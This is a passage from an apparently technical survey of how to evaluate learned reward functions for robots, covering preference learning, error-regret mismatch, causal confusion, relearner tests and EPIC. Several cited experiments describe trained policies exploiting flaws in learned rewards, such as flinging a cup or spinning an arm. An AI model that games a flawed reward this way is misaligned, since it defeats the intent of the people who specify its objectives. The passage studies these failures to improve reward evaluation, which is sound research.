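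An approximate reference plan can change the pattern of scores. The estimate (0.024, 0.976) leads to plan C in training, for a relative reward of 0.87. If the planner also settled on C when given the true weights, the score would rise to 1. A weak reference plan makes the gap between training and test scores look larger than it is when it occurs in training, and smaller when it occurs in the test. The experimenter should score every plan found so far on that instance under w*, including those that other estimates produced, rerun the planner with w* from several starting guesses, and use the best plan as the reference. Here, comparing C with plan A would reveal the error, because A has a true reward of 0.83 and C only 0.72.

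The hardest cause to detect is a feature that the system computes differently in the new setting. Suppose the estimate is (0.4, 0.6), which correctly leads to E, but the sensors in the new building record comfort at half its real value. D now scores 0.39 and E only 0.28, so the robot takes D. With the true weights and the same readings, the planner would still pick E, by 0.31 to 0.305. The experimenter sees a perfect training score, a test score of 0.58 after scoring both plans with the correct features, and a robot that is too fast and not comfortable enough. Even the planner-failure test would lead the experimenter to blame the weights if it used the sensor readings, or the search if it used the correct features, although the planner chose the higher-scoring plan given its inputs.

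The 2026 study by Tung and colleagues shows how easily feature definitions can shift. In its navigation simulations, the terrain features were the proportions of the route on each surface, while the reward for its user study used the distances. Twenty metres of asphalt is 0.2 of a 100-metre route but only 0.02 of a one-kilometre route. Nobody transferred weights between the two versions, but a robot that did would misjudge long routes. In the tabletop task of the user study, the features counted the waypoints of a path above each type of object. If another planner placed waypoints twice as densely, the count would double for a path of the same length, and the same weight for the laptop would have twice the effect.

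The check runs the new system's feature code on a stored training plan and its original map. The resulting feature values should match the stored ones. The map has to stay the same because features depend on the surroundings, and the same path may cross grass in one map and gravel in another. This check can't find faults in the new building's sensors, so someone has to measure a few plans by hand to find those.

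### A robot arm that stopped reaching for its goal

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, found what looks like a poor estimate in a user study. Fifteen participants taught a robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding a block and keeping its gripper low. The reward's three features were the gripper's average distance to the goal, average height above the table and average distance to the block. Each participant used two systems. One applied inverse reinforcement learning to five demonstrations, which the participant gave by steering the arm with a keyboard. The other, DemPref, combined one demonstration with 15 preference questions.

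The robot then learned to move in simulation from the reward each system produced, using a reinforcement learning method called PPO. Participants judged its movements on the real arm. Palan and colleagues varied the scene between training and testing, and used two test scenes. Participants significantly preferred the DemPref robot. In many cases, the robot that had learned only from demonstrations didn't reach for the goal.

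Palan and colleagues found that inverse reinforcement learning had in several cases given too much weight to avoiding the block. In one of the test scenes, the block was closer to the robot than in training, and the learned reward lost more from going near it than it gained from reaching the goal. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that reaching brings the gripper half a metre closer to the goal on average, and that it also brings the gripper 0.2 metres closer to the block in training but 0.4 metres closer in the test. Reaching is worthwhile if

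(weight on the block) / (weight on the goal) < 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 in training, and < 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 in the test

A user whose true ratio is 0.5 wants the robot to reach in both training and the test. A robot with a learned ratio of 2 reaches in training but stays away in the test.

Several of the signs fit this explanation. The failure occurred where the block's new position made the trade-off sharper, and the robot changed abruptly from reaching to not reaching. It stayed too far from both the block and the goal, as it would if the weight on avoidance were too high. The two systems also resemble estimates that tied in training, because Palan and colleagues chose the number of demonstrations and questions so that both systems brought a simulated learner about equally close to the true reward. But real participants struggled with the keyboard, so the later difference may come from bad demonstrations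 as much as from the new scene.

More evidence is missing on the training side. Palan and colleagues report the participants' ratings but no relative rewards or learned weights, and they don't state how well the robot reached in the training scene. They describe the problem as overfitting, which implies a high training score and a low test score, but the published results don't establish that the training score was high.

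PPO is also an approximate planner, so it could have failed to find a reaching movement that scored higher under the learned reward than staying away. Palan and colleagues' explanation matches the other outcome of Ng's test, in which staying away scores higher, but they don't report the two scores. They could have checked this directly by taking a successful movement that the robot made with DemPref in the same scene and scoring it under the reward learned from demonstrations. A general failure of PPO is unlikely, because DemPref suffered much less from the problem with the same robot and planner.

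The reason for the excessive weight is less certain. People probably want the arm to miss the block and don't care whether it misses by 40 or 60 centimetres, but a linear reward for average distance gives every extra centimetre the same value. Mehrdad and colleagues used an obstacle feature that drops to zero beyond a set margin, which avoids this problem, though one of the rival methods still gave it too much weight. Palan and colleagues expected better features and more varied training scenes to help. It would take a further experiment to tell whether the cause was too few answers or a wrong model.

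Bıyık and colleagues repeat this account in their 2020 paper and correct a slip in the original, whose text calls the pictured test scene the training scene. Later work suggests that overfitting is common in inverse reinforcement learning, though it can take a different form. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show a reward learned from four demonstrated paths to a central goal that was high only near those paths, so an agent starting elsewhere got little guidance. The arm's reward, by contrast, gave clear guidance in the new scene, but in the wrong direction.

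### Why a small gap can be misleading

A small gap shows only that the errors in the weights did little harm on the test instances. The estimate (0.5, 0.5) leads to the right choice on every instance that has no switching point between 0.3 and 0.5. If each test instance had one switching point, and these points were spread evenly from 0 to 1, only one instance in five would reveal the error. With five random instances, there would be a 33% chance that none of them revealed it.

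Similar instances are worse, because their switching points lie close together. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a maze with several goal squares. A person who demonstrates the task repeatedly in the same maze always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner gets no information about the others. Testing in mazes with the same nearest goal would show no gap, however many the experimenter used. Likewise, if Palan and colleagues had tested the robot arm only in scenes where the block was as far away as in training, the excessive weight on avoidance might never have shown.

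A few well-chosen instances can narrow down the true weights more than many similar ones. Suppose there are two features, the planner is exact, and the learned w₁ is 0.5. If the robot picks the user's preferred plan on one instance where the best plan changes at w₁ = 0.45 and on another where it changes at 0.55, the true w₁ must lie between those values. A hundred successes on instances where the best plan changes only at 0.9 would show just that the true w₁ is below 0.9.

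## The same failure in learned reward models for control

Engineers cannot always list the features that matter to a user. For a robot that feeds a person or scratches an itch, they may instead train a neural network to compute the reward. The network takes the robot's state and action at each moment and returns a number, and a trajectory's reward is the sum of these numbers. Training still uses pairwise comparisons and the Bradley–Terry rule, but it adjusts thousands of parameters instead of a few weights. Reinforcement learning then replaces the planner. It searches by trial and error for a policy (a rule for choosing the next action in each state) that earns as much learned reward as possible.

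In the examples with linear weights, the failure appeared when the robot moved to a new instance. With a neural reward, it can appear even in the task the comparisons were about, because training the policy leads the robot into situations that few comparisons covered.

### Accuracy, learned reward and true reward

Suppose a robot arm can move in one of three ways to hand a cup to a person. Engineers have recorded many handovers and trained a reward model on comparisons between them.

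| Motion | Share of recordings | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Hurried | 39% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Flinging | 1% | 0 | 1.5 |

The engineers test the model on new pairs of recordings that show two different motions. It ranks 96% of them correctly and errs only on the few pairs that include flinging. They then train a policy on the learned reward. The policy flings the cup every time, which earns a learned reward of 1.5, more than the careful motion would earn, but a true reward of 0.

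With a real user, the engineers could see only the accuracy and the learned reward, and both look good. The failure appears only in the true reward, so held-out accuracy cannot substitute for relative reward.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this combination of low error and high regret an *error-regret mismatch*. They worked out when it can happen. Let D be the distribution of states and actions in the training data, R the true reward and R̂ the learned one. The expected error is

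E_D[ |R̂ − R| ] / range(R)

where the range is the highest reward minus the lowest. Let J(π) be the total true reward that a policy π earns on average, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. The regret of the policy is

Reg(π) = (max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J)

which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. Unlike relative reward, it stays the same if someone adds a constant to the reward. In the cup example, the expected error is 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.015 and the regret is 1.

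A data distribution is *safe* for an error level ε and a regret level L if every reward model with an expected error of at most ε leads to a regret below L. The definition assumes that reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward.

Fluri and colleagues proved that if the data give every state and action some probability, a small enough ε makes them safe. It is sufficient that

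ε < ((1 − γ) / √2) · (range(J) / range(R)) · min D(s, a) · L

where min D(s, a) is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action. The cup task has only one decision, so γ is 0 and both ranges are 1. For L = 0.5, the formula requires an error below 0.0035. In this small case, anything below 0.01 is enough. To make flinging look as good as the careful motion, the model has to be wrong by a full point in total, and the cheapest place to be wrong is the motion that makes up 1% of the data.

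A real robot has so many states and actions that some hardly ever appear in the data. If one recording in a million showed flinging, the error would have to be below one in a million to rule it out.

In practice, engineers are more likely to choose an acceptable error first. For that case, Fluri and colleagues proved that the data are unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least L and visits only states and actions whose total probability in the data is below ε. With ε = 0.02, the cup data are unsafe because flinging makes up 1% of them. If it had made up 10%, the same false value of 1.5 would have produced an error of 0.15, and the engineers would have rejected the model. More recordings of flinging would therefore help. But if there were 50 different bad motions, they could not each make up more than 2% of the recordings.

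The two results are compatible because the accuracy a model needs to be safe depends on the data. A sufficiently accurate model is safe for any given data, but no single level of accuracy is safe for all data.

The mismatch arises because optimising the policy changes which actions the robot takes. Flinging makes up 1% of the recordings but 100% of the trained policy's behaviour, so the model's error is 0.015 on the recordings and 1.5 on the trained policy's behaviour. In ordinary supervised learning, low test error is a good guide to later performance because later cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Here, optimisation shifts the policy towards actions the model overrates. Fluri and colleagues found that the problem can persist even when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy.

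These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case and leaves open how many real failures the theory explains.

### Three robots with accurate reward models

Experiments found the mismatch before the theory explained it. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on a known true reward and mixed random actions into its behaviour to get good and bad trajectories. Comparing every pair of 324 trajectories gave 52,326 error-free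 preferences for training. They tested the reward model on 1,770 pairs from 60 other trajectories.

They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward. In the last three columns of the table, the policy trained on the learned reward comes first.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Learned reward earned | True reward earned | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
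| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scores higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward does. By the planner-failure test, reinforcement learning was therefore not at fault. The result was different in a fourth task, in which a simulated runner called HalfCheetah has to move forward quickly. With the largest data set, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 191 on that reward, while the policy trained on the true reward would have scored 816. Reinforcement learning had missed a much better policy, so the poor result is not evidence against the learned reward. Tien and colleagues attribute this exception to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed.

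The feeding robot learned the wrong version of a relevant feature, using the signed distance from the spoon to the mouth instead of the absolute distance. The two predict the answers about equally well in the recordings, because the spoon approaches the mouth from the front in nearly all of them. But the signed distance keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

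In Reacher, joint speed happened to correlate slightly with reward in the training data, and the network learned this correlation. The policy then spun the arm far faster than in any recording, so a small error produced a large learned reward. A linear learner with a small wrong weight on speed could fail in the same way if a test instance allowed much higher speeds than training did.

More comparisons of the same kind did not reliably help. Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the reward model's held-out accuracy on Reacher from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In the feeding task, the true reward rose from −153.0 to −27.4 but stayed far below the achievable level.

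Tien and colleagues also tried two remedies. Penalising the policy for leaving the training distribution made its performance worse. They then repeatedly collected trajectories from the latest policy, added comparisons of them to the data and retrained both the reward model and the policy. After 50 rounds, the reward model's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

Some failures came from missing information, which is a form of model misspecification. In one version of the feeding task, hiding the food from the reward model cut the success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time, so the policy didn't need to see the food.

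Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe the same breakdown as a loss of correlation. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as ordinary human driving. In their traffic simulation, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. When they trained policies on proxies for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language models, the correlation broke down and the trained policies earned less true reward than the base policies. A correlation between two rewards, like one between training and test scores, is valid only for the behaviour on which it was measured.

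### Training a fresh policy

Many systems learn the reward and the policy together. The current policy produces trajectories, a person compares them, the system updates the reward, and the policy trains on the new version. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney et al., 2023) calls the policy in this loop the *sampler*. Researchers usually report how well the sampler performs, but good performance doesn't prove that the final reward is good. At each stage, the sampler needed only a reward that would improve its current behavior, and the system could correct the reward later.

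They test the learned reward by freezing it, training a new policy on it from a random start, and scoring this *relearner* under the true reward. The sampler's score is analogous to a training score, and the relearner's to a test score, although both policies perform the same task.

McKinney and colleagues ran the test on HalfCheetah with 2,000 simulated comparisons per run. They varied the sampler's total training from one million to eight million steps without changing the number of comparisons. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward. As the samplers trained longer, they performed better, but the relearners performed worse. An engineer who chose the setting by the sampler's performance would have picked the rewards least useful for training a new policy.

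This is probably because a well-trained sampler mostly produces good running, so most comparisons are between good trajectories. The reward model therefore learns little about how to distinguish clumsy movement from slightly less clumsy movement, a distinction a new policy needs at the start. McKinney and colleagues propose this explanation after finding that the comparisons from an eight-million-step run were concentrated at high rewards, while those from a one-million-step run covered the whole range.

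In a grid world with two rooms, the sampler mostly stayed in the room that gave reward, and the reward network assigned false high rewards to places in the other room. Relearners trained on a single network sometimes did much better than their samplers, and almost as often did much worse. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers' performance hardly changed. In another grid world, training the sampler for longer did not harm the relearners, so the HalfCheetah result doesn't hold in every environment.

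An engineer who needs one policy for one unchanging task can keep the sampler and discard the reward. Retraining matters when the engineer needs to reuse the reward, for example with a better algorithm or a different robot.

### A wrong reward that worked by luck

A successful transfer can also mislead. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict reward in a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square in either the top left or the bottom right corner. They trained it on the true reward for each move, which is easier to learn from than comparisons.

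The network had learned to return 1 when no goal was visible and 0 when one was. This matches the true reward on every move in the training world because the agent covers the goal square when it reaches it. Michaud and colleagues confirmed the rule with images they edited by hand. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal.

They then built a world with goals in both corners. One goal always stays visible, so the rule should fail. The outputs changed to about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. But reaching a goal still earned more, and a policy trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

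Nothing in the second world would make the wrong rule lead to different choices than the right one, just as some instances have no switching point between the learned and true weights. Michaud and colleagues describe a world where the choices would differ, because it has an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. The learned reward would send the agent straight to that object, and the agent would earn no true reward.

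Their experiment with the video game Seaquest shows why the comparison policy matters too. The network had learned to use the on-screen score instead of the gameplay. When they removed the score, the return of a policy trained on the learned reward fell from 712 to 540, and the return of one trained on the true reward fell from 1,746 to 934. The ratio of the first return to the second therefore rose from 0.41 to 0.58, although the learned reward had become noisier and its policy worse.

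### Rewards fitted to one learning algorithm

An exact planner's plan depends only on the reward and the instance, apart from ties, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning also depends on the algorithm, its settings and the initial policy. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured how much this dependence matters for rewards written by hand.

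Booth and colleagues' agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, so it is a linear reward with four weights. They ranked reward functions by how many steps the agent spent without hunger over all of training, then changed one part of the learning method and ranked them again. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

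| Change | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, six pairs | 107 | −0.08 to 0.25 |

A reward's performance with one method therefore barely predicted its performance with another. One reward function gave the agent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99. The score covers all of training, so it penalises slow learning as well as bad final behaviour, and the final policies may have differed less than these correlations suggest.

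Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to design a reward for this task. Of these, 22 tried several rewards and chose a final one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of the 22 had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. This definition of overfitting is lenient, since a reward that was best for two algorithms could still count as overfitted because of the third.

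The layout also mattered. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the submitted rewards led to the right behaviour under an exact planner, but only 47% did in every layout. One participant gave the agent 0.5 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty and 1 point for being neither. The best policy was to go and eat when the food was nearby, but to stay at the water and collect 0.5 points per step when the food was in the opposite corner. This reward failed because the instance changed, with no learning algorithm involved.

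A theorem about language models helps explain why the algorithm and the starting policy matter. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied *reward variance*, which measures how much the learned reward differs between the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. A model that gives 0.501 to a good output and 0.500 to a bad one ranks them correctly, so an exact planner would choose the good one. But a standard reinforcement learning method, which improves the policy in small steps, gets almost no signal from such a small difference. Razin and colleagues proved that the time to reach a given improvement grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the variance. Training can therefore be slower with a perfectly accurate reward model than with an inaccurate one. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works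 well for one starting policy can fail for another.

A similar effect seems to have occurred in robotics. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models to estimate a robot's progress from video. One version learned only from relations such as "dropping a cup reduces progress". On held-out failures, it satisfied 59% of these relations, compared with 54% for a combined version that also learned from elapsed time in successful demonstrations. But its estimates within a trajectory varied by only 0.002 on average, compared with 0.51 for the combined version. Policies trained with the combined version did better on all four tasks.

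Testing a reward in ten buildings with one algorithm therefore cannot show whether the result came from the reward itself or from how well it suits that algorithm. A better design tests every combination of several instances and several algorithms. For each combination, the experimenter also trains a policy on the true reward with the same algorithm and budget. If that policy fails too, the algorithm or the budget may be the cause. If it succeeds where the policy trained on the learned reward fails, the learned reward is poorly suited to training with that algorithm. The planner-failure test can then show whether the learned reward also favours the wrong behaviour.

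### Robot reward models in 2026

Recent robot reward models take a video of a robot and a description of its task as input. Most of the evidence on them is more encouraging than the earlier experiments. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to different levels of accuracy in three simulated tasks, then trained policies with each. The reward models' accuracy on held-out trajectories had a correlation of 0.83 with the policies' success.

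They also tested two models on a real robot arm, with rewards from a human observer as the comparison. The arm had to put a toy monkey on a towel or open a drawer.

| Reward | Average error on a five-point scale | Monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
| Human observer | – | 75% | 90% |

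The more accurate reward model trained the better policy on both tasks, though each success rate comes from only 20 trials. Lee and colleagues started from policies that had learned from demonstrations, while Tien and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. A policy that starts near sensible behaviour is probably less likely to reach behaviour that the reward model overrates. The simulated comparison also included a reward model with no training on the tasks, which widened the range of quality and so probably raised the correlation.

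*Large Reward Models* (2026) reports a case in which the shift did no harm. A reward model ranked 80% of pairs correctly on trajectories from a policy trained on demonstrations, and 93% on trajectories from one that had gone through reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning raised the success rate only from 55.6% to 58.9% in the main simulated benchmark, so the policy may not have moved far from the demonstrations.

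In *Robometer* (2026), adding comparisons between trajectories to a model of task progress improved both its evaluation scores and the policies trained with it. But when Nie and colleagues added such comparisons to their own progress model, the average success rate during training was 19.4%, against 19.6% without them. They also tested Robometer itself on four groups of simulated tasks. It beat a plain success-or-failure reward on two groups and did worse on the other two, in one case reaching 56% success against 66% for the plain reward. This rival team used a different starting policy and learning algorithm, and Booth and colleagues found that changes of this kind matter.

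High accuracy can also depend on an easy test. *Position* (2026), a paper on the data that robot reward models need, tested three such models on videos of real robot failures. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly in simple pick-and-place tasks but did worse when the quality of the movement mattered. They rewarded signs of progress too much and penalized bad behaviour along the way too little.

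### What carries over from linear weights

Errors in a linear reward are easier to detect than errors in a network. A linear reward's error on any plan is (ŵ − w*) · φ(T), so the same few wrong weights affect every plan. If the training plans vary in every feature direction, a linear reward that matches the true one on all of them must match it everywhere. A network can match the true reward on every recording and still be wrong by any amount on a motion that no recording contains. For the same reason, a few comparisons that include the strength of each preference can determine a linear reward but generally not a network.

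In their worst-case theorems, Wilde and Alonso-Mora fix the learned weights and look for an instance on which those weights fail, while Fluri and colleagues fix the task and look for a reward model that passes the accuracy test but still fails. An engineer using a neural reward has to consider both kinds of failure, because a reward that works under optimisation in one building may still fail in the next.

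The lower limit on relative reward does carry over. Suppose that no true reward is negative, that every learned reward is positive, and that R/R̂ lies between m and M for every state and action. If the policy is optimal for the learned reward, the same three inequalities as for weights show that

relative reward ≥ m/M

With linear weights, the ratios came from a short list of numbers, but here they have to hold in every situation the robot could reach. A low average error on the recordings does not ensure that. In the cup example, the ratio is 1 for the careful and hurried motions, which make up 99% of the data, but 0 for flinging, so the guaranteed minimum is 0.

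## Judging an estimate when the true preferences are unknown

An engineer who doesn't know a customer's true weights cannot compute relative reward, but can still check the learned weights for problems. The least demanding method uses only the posterior that the learner already has. Others need more answers from the customer, and some compare whole reward functions or rankings of plans.

### Planning with many possible weights

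The engineer can draw about a hundred weight vectors from the posterior, plan with each one on the new instance, and compare the plans. In the example with plans A to E, every weight vector that fits the user's two answers gives plan A in training, but in the test the vectors split 55 to 45 between D and E. Sampling reveals this split before the robot acts on the new instance, and without asking the user another question.

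Counting different plans works badly when plans can vary continuously, because almost every sample then gives a slightly different path. It is more useful to calculate how much the user could lose. If the user's weights were w, the regret of a plan T̂ would be

regret(T̂, w) = R(T_w, w) − R(T̂, w)

where T_w is the planner's best plan for w. On the training instance, the regret of A is zero for every sample. On the test instance, both plans carry a risk:

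| Plan | Largest possible loss | Average loss over the posterior | Loss for the actual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0 |

Choosing by either the worst case or the average gives D, which is the wrong plan for this user. Posterior disagreement can therefore show that a choice is risky, but not which choice is right. To find that out, the engineer has to ask the user to compare D with E.

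*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* includes a similar calculation that needs no samples. If the answers are free of errors, linear programming finds the smallest and largest reward difference between two plans over all the weights that fit. Random samples can miss these extremes. For D minus E, the difference ranges from −0.49 to 0.59, so some possible users prefer D and others prefer E. The paper uses the width of this range to choose the next question, but the calculation would also work as a check on a finished estimate.

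Noisy answers never rule out any weights completely, so the largest possible loss may come from weights that are almost certainly wrong. In their work on slider answers, Wilde and colleagues multiply each loss by the posterior density of the weights before taking the maximum. The result is no longer an amount of reward and is hard to explain to a customer. A percentile of the loss is easier to interpret. In the example, the user's loss from choosing D has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.43.

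### When a narrow posterior misleads

If all the samples agree, the user's answers leave no doubt, provided that the learner's model is right. Suppose the user dislikes noise, which none of the model's features measure, and the faster route in the training building is always the quieter one. The user keeps choosing fast routes, and the posterior narrows around a high weight on speed. In the next building, every sample still leads to the fast route, even though it is now the louder one. Asking more questions in the first building would only narrow the posterior further.

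Overestimating the user's reliability has a similar effect. Suppose two weight vectors predict opposite answers to each of ten questions, and the user's answers match the first vector six times. If the user answers correctly 70% of the time, the odds in favour of the first vector are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5 to 1. A learner that assumes the user is correct 95% of the time would calculate odds of (0.95/0.05)², or 361 to 1, and so assign the first vector a probability above 99%.

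A narrow prior can also make the samples agree. If the designer of the Lavaland robot had assumed from the start that the weight on lava was close to zero, training without lava would never have corrected that assumption, and all the samples would lead the robot across the lava.

Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that people may consider features the robot lacks, may not follow a linear reward, or may be unsure. Their model treats all of this as noise in the slider's position. A high noise setting keeps the posterior from becoming too narrow, but it can't show what the model is missing. They chose the setting in a pilot with three people, who each answered 30 questions. They learned from 20 of the answers at each of 20 noise levels and kept the level that best predicted the other ten.

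### Predicting held-out answers

Answers that the learner has not seen can test the posterior as well as the noise setting. *Prediction accuracy* is the share of held-out answers that the estimate gets right. *Log-likelihood* also takes account of how probable the posterior made each answer. Wilde and colleagues compute it as

log-likelihood = log E[ P(held-out answers | w) ]

where the average is over weights from the posterior. Higher is better, and 0 would mean that the posterior had predicted every answer with certainty. In the example of the overconfident learner, both measures would help, since a learner that expects to predict 95% of the answers and gets 60% has the wrong model.

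High noise makes log-likelihood look better than it should. Wilde and colleagues explain that if the model allows the user to put the slider almost anywhere, a bad prediction costs little. Their simulations with higher noise showed this effect, with almost no difference between three ways of choosing questions. A calculation with ten two-way choices shows how large it can be:

| Estimate | Correct predictions | Log-likelihood, assuming 95% reliable answers | Log-likelihood, assuming 60% |
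|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 7 of 10 | −9.3 | −6.3 |
| Useless | 5 of 10 | −15.2 | −7.1 |

The useless estimate scores higher under the noisy model than the useful one does under the other model. The difference between the two estimates' scores also shrinks from 5.9 to 0.8 under the noisy model. Log-likelihoods are therefore comparable only if the noise model is the same, and reporting accuracy next to them helps.

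Both measures can mislead if the questions are poorly chosen. In the example, every weight from 1/7 to 6/7 correctly predicts any comparison that includes plan A, so an estimate in that range could fail the test and still score 100% accuracy on held-out questions about A. The held-out questions must also come from new instances. Random questions mostly compare mediocre plans, which the robot would never choose. In the driving simulation of Wilde and colleagues, a learner that concentrated on nearly optimal plans predicted held-out answers worse than one that asked random questions, but after five slider questions the first learner's plans earned a higher relative reward (0.96 against 0.89).

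### Two user studies that gave different answers

Wilde and colleagues measured both prediction and satisfaction in a study with human participants. Participants taught a Fetch robot serving drinks which drink to bring, how fast and how high to move, and how to deal with a pan in its way. The researchers compared slider answers with a three-way choice between one motion, the other and "about equal". After ten questions with each method, participants saw the best of 120 stored motions under the learned weights and rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted their preferences. They also answered ten random slider questions that were withheld from the learner.

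| Study | Method | Log-likelihood | Rating of the motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 people | Slider, informative questions | −29.7 | 4.2 |
| 18 people | Slider, random questions | −36.2 | 3.6 |
| 18 people | Three-way choice, random questions | −51.2 | 3.9 |
| 14 people | Slider, informative questions | −28.8 | 4.5 |
| 14 people | Three-way choice, informative questions | −46.0 | 4.2 |

The methods differed significantly in log-likelihood, with p below 0.001 for every comparison. Ratings did not differ significantly between the slider and the three-way choice, and with random questions the three-way choice had the higher average rating. Informative questions got better ratings than random ones, but the difference was only marginally significant.

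Wilde and colleagues suggest that ten questions were enough to find a motion people liked, whichever way they answered. The slider may still have taught the robot more about how to rank the motions nobody would choose, but that knowledge would be of no use in this task, though it might help in another. The studies can't settle this, because the rated motion came from the same scene and the same 120 motions as the training questions, which makes the ratings in effect training scores.

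These log-likelihoods are also hard to judge. The slider had 21 positions, so assigning them equal probability would score about −30.4 on ten answers, assuming natural logarithms. At the paper's noise level, even someone who knew the user's weights exactly would average around −27. By this estimate, the best method did slightly better than guessing and the three-way choice did far worse than guessing, which suggests that its posterior was often confident about the wrong positions. Predicting a position also requires knowing how far a person tends to move the slider, which has little to do with their preferences.

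Wilde and colleagues checked whether the slider had an unfair advantage by replacing part of the validation set, so that three of its six answers were three-way choices. The slider methods still did significantly better, but the other three answers came from the slider, so some of the unfair advantage may have remained.

### Asking people about plans on new instances

The most direct test is to show the user what the robot would do on a new instance. A rating of a single plan is easy to collect, but it has no fixed reference point. A user who sees only plan D might rate it 4 out of 5 because it is fast, without knowing that the more comfortable plan E was possible. Asking the user to compare D and E would reveal the error.

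Such a test needs a good alternative to the robot's plan. Since the reference plan is unknown, the engineer can use plans from other posterior samples, from another learning method and from equal weights. The posterior samples also help the engineer choose test instances, because a comparison is most informative where the samples lead to different plans and the possible regret is high. The test still needs a few random instances to estimate how often the robot fails and to find harm from a missing feature, which can occur even where all the samples agree.

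As in simulation, the engineer has to freeze the estimate before the comparison. The same planner has to produce all the plans, from several starting guesses, or the user may judge the planner instead of the estimate. The user should see the plans in random order, without knowing which method produced which.

Small studies can detect only large differences. With one comparison from each of 14 people, at least 12 would have to prefer the same method for the result to be significant at the 5% level. If people prefer one method 75% of the time, about 30 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the same chance requires about 200 comparisons. Asking each person ten times does not multiply the number of independent comparisons by ten, since one person's answers all reflect the same preferences.

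Even a large study of this kind gives no upper limit on the loss, because the user may prefer the robot's plan to every alternative offered when a much better plan exists that no planner found.

### Comparing reward functions with EPIC and DARD

Engineers working with neural reward models have no short list of weights to compare, and training a policy on every candidate reward is expensive. *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC, measures the distance between two reward functions without training a policy. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced it to deal with the fact that very different numbers can reward the same behaviour. For example, a designer can pay a robot for moving closer to the goal and charge it for moving away:

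R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and Φ any function of the state. Changing the reward this way is called potential shaping. The added rewards cancel out over a long trajectory, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policy stays the same.

EPIC first removes the shaping by converting each reward into a standard form:

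C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where the average is over random states S and S′ and a random action A. It then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, or moves from one state to the next. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. For a linear reward whose standardised features vary independently and by the same amount, ρ is simply the alignment, so EPIC cannot separate the estimates (0.5, 0.5) and (0.024, 0.976) either. Both are at a distance of 0.19 from the true weights.

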